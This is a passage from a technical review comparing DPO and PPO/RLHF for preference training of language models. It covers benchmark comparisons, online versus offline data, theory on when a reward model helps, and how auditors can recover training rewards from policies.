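| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers from SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the starting model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Making the starting model more familiar with the data helped DPO considerably, and so did removing some pairs. PPO needed neither step, probably because it trains on answers the policy has just written. After four rounds of DPO, the model was as safe as the one trained with PPO but much less helpful. A learned reward model labelled the new answers in those rounds, so the improvement doesn't show that developers don't need one.

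On CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems, Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs. After one pass, the model wrote meaningless fragments and solved nothing. Repeated DPO solved 3.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the model before preference training and 22.4% for PPO. The source of the data can't easily explain all of this, since repeated DPO also failed to improve the models on APPS, where they were trained mostly on their own programs. However, when all five of a model's attempts at an APPS problem were wrong, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, so some mismatch between the training data and the model's own programs remained.

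### Which method produces better models

These programming results show PPO's largest advantage in the head-to-head studies from 2024. Xu and colleagues found a smaller advantage on dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against repeated DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on a wider range of tasks. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with each method on the same preference data and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

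PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred unsafe answers. Training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. DPO may have scored lower because it followed the volunteers' preferences more closely. On the other four datasets, PPO was about 0.2 points behind on average.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, the average score of DPO models ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A better reward model didn't always produce a better policy. Adding data raised a 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Enlarging the original reward model to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's average from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the gain in maths.

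The 2026 comparisons use newer models and have no consistent winner. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, PPO beats DPO by 0.24 on SmolLM-3B, loses by 0.22 on Llama-3.2-3B, and nearly ties it on another model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* finds that the ranking can reverse with model size. At 3 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning on example answers reached 18.35% accuracy, ahead of DPO at 14.44% and SimPO at 6.90%. At 7 billion, SimPO reached 85.82%, DPO 83.85%, and plain fine-tuning 76.42%. The paper attributes the reversal to scale. But accuracy rarely jumps by nearly 70 points between neighbouring sizes, as DPO's did, so something else, such as answer formatting, may have lowered the smaller model's scores. DPO's standard deviation across seeds was 2.01 points at 3 billion parameters, about as large as SimPO's lead over it at 7 billion.

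### Online and offline data

PPO and ordinary DPO differ in both their loss and their data. PPO trains *online*, on answers from the current policy, while ordinary DPO trains *offline*, on pairs collected beforehand. DPO can also train on answers generated during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes versions in which the model that generates the answers receives the latest weights every *s* steps. Training is fully online when *s* is 1 and gets closer to offline as *s* increases.

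In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to isolate the effect of the data. They trained 770-million-parameter policies on four preference datasets relabelled by an 11-billion-parameter gold model. For online training, they trained a smaller preference model on these labels to judge the policy's new answers. Online training generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence, and its best policies were better on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

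Offline training on all the pairs from an online run, in random order, barely helped except on Chatbot Arena, so the wider variety of online answers can't be the main advantage. Slight shuffling did no harm. Pairs written by the finished online policy, which was much better than the starting model, also produced poor results. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. These results suggest that training benefits from answers close to those the policy currently writes, and that their absolute quality matters less.

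In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the implicit rewards of offline policies correctly ordered 60% to 70% of the pairs in the preference dataset, while those of online policies correctly ordered slightly under 50%, even though the online policies wrote better answers. On the policies' own answers, neither kind of policy's implicit rewards did significantly better than guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal, in which case auditors can't use the log-ratio formula to recover the training reward. Beigi and colleagues recovered rewards from PPO policies more successfully, but their models were about nine times larger, and their test answers may have been easier to tell apart.

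### When a reward model should help

In theory, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if both have unlimited data and networks that can represent the right solution. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a network can't represent that solution. A network's *model class* is the set of functions it can represent. The policy class is adequate if it contains the best policy, and the reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward.

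| | Adequate reward class | Weak reward class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate policy class | Both methods find the best policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Weak policy class | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either can win |

A small example shows how a weak policy class hurts DPO. Suppose the question about boiling an egg has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. Beta is 1, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The policy can learn only one number, how much to favour each step up in length, so it can't favour the medium answer over both others. The last column shows the average true reward minus the KL penalty, which both methods are meant to maximise.

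| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Reward minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.000 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 23% | 32% | 45% | 1.055 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 31% | 48% | 1.051 |
| DPO, only short against medium | 2% | 12% | 87% | 0.444 |
| DPO, only medium against long | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.313 |

RLHF finds the best compromise that this policy can express. DPO comes close when the data covers every pair, but with one-sided data it does worse than the reference model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses the same weakness. DPO fits the closest reward that the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears. An explicit reward model trained on one-sided data would also lack information, so the result in the RLHF row requires a good reward model.

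In the RLHF row, the log ratio rises by about 0.33 with each step up in length. An auditor recovering the reward from these ratios would conclude that training rewarded the long answer most, although the medium answer has the highest true reward. Further training would not fix this, because this is already the best policy in its class.

If the policy can give the answers any probabilities but the reward model can learn only one number for length, DPO finds the true optimum, with a value of 1.309, while RLHF with equally common pairs stays at 1.051. If the policy and reward model have the same limit, RLHF and offline DPO produce the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can beat both in this case, because it fits the reward on the answers the policy gives. But if only the policy class is limited, sampling online does not necessarily close the gap with RLHF.

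Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model to weaken it. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO won when only the reward model was weak. These small experiments support the theory, but in a real training run nobody knows whether the policy or the reward model is too weak, so almost any result can seem to confirm it. For example, Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model. But PPO also lost there when it had the true reward, so poor optimisation must be at least part of the reason.

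### Learning from a limited number of labels

Shi and colleagues also explain why a reward model might learn faster even if both model classes are adequate. The reward model only has to score a finished answer, while the policy has to choose each token according to what may follow it. Those choices depend on the reference model's behavior as well as the reward, so the policy may depend on many features even when the reward depends on only a few.

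For two-token answers with a reward that depends on *k* of *d* features, the squared error of a reward model trained on *n* labelled pairs provably shrinks in proportion to *k* log *d*/*n*, while DPO's can't shrink faster than *d*/*n*. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, *k* log *d*/*n* is about 14 times smaller than *d*/*n*, ignoring constants.

That result needs an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is usually too slow to compute. For a practical estimator, they prove only that the error is at most about √(*k* log *d*/*n*). Their lower limit on DPO's error applies once *n* is around *d*<sup>2</sup>, or a million pairs in this example. At that size, the practical estimator's guaranteed error is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The proof therefore doesn't establish an advantage for a reward model that a developer could easily train. In their experiments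 with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models did learn more accurately than DPO when data was scarce.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues ask why training a reward model and then using it to train the policy should produce a better model than DPO. The reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, and the policy's new answers contain no new human judgements.

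One study compared offline and online training of Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both so that only the data differed. The online method sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with an explicit reward model, and used the best and worst as a preference pair. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's across different amounts of preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same labels.

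One hypothesis is that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. If so, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the labels, and the second stage only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports this hypothesis.

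Their explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. When they tested this with two-word summaries, the online round added only about 1 percentage point. It brought no improvement when they used ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order. To check a summary by this score, a model has to know the human-written one, which it could then simply write.

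Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account, since their policy learned to rank routes without being able to generate them. However, they didn't test whether training on a simple reward model leads to better policies. Their explanation, that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words, would also fit both of Swamy and colleagues' tests, because two-word summaries leave little room for rewording and ROUGE-L rewards exact word matches. A task with long answers, where quality depends on meaning but is hard to check, would help distinguish the two explanations.

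### What developers use

Developers now often combine the methods. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 with DPO and then reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, both built for complex reasoning, also learned through online reinforcement learning. *StatLLaMA* follows DPO with more fine-tuning for its final task. An auditor can therefore learn more from a pipeline's checkpoints and the order of its training stages than from a label such as "trained with DPO".

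Offline DPO is the easiest case to audit. The reference model stays fixed, and if the developer publishes the preference data, an auditor can read every comparison that influenced the policy. Online training creates new comparisons as it runs, so the auditor needs the developer's logs to see them. However, online training usually has an explicit reward model that the auditor can test.

Many of the changes that improve quality also make the reference model move. Swamy and colleagues' online DPO measures changes from whichever policy wrote the data, and in Xu and colleagues' repeated DPO, each round starts from the previous round's policy. Suppose a developer runs *k* rounds with the same reward and beta, and each round reaches its optimum. The final policy is then

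$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

An auditor who compares a model trained for *k* rounds with the starting model π₀ recovers *k* times the reward. After four rounds, a true reward gap of 0.5 between two answers looks like a gap of 2, so the auditor would predict that labellers prefer the better answer 88% of the time instead of 62%. The ranking is still correct, and dividing by the number of rounds corrects the scale. If the reward model changed between rounds, the auditor recovers the sum of several rewards, and the ranking may match none of them.

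The reward estimate from Xu and colleagues' best version of PPO is harder to correct, because the reference model was a running average that began at the starting checkpoint and changed throughout training. The auditor therefore has no number of rounds to divide by. Unless the developer saved the average along the way, the auditor can compare the final policy with the starting model but can't tell how much this exaggerates the reward.
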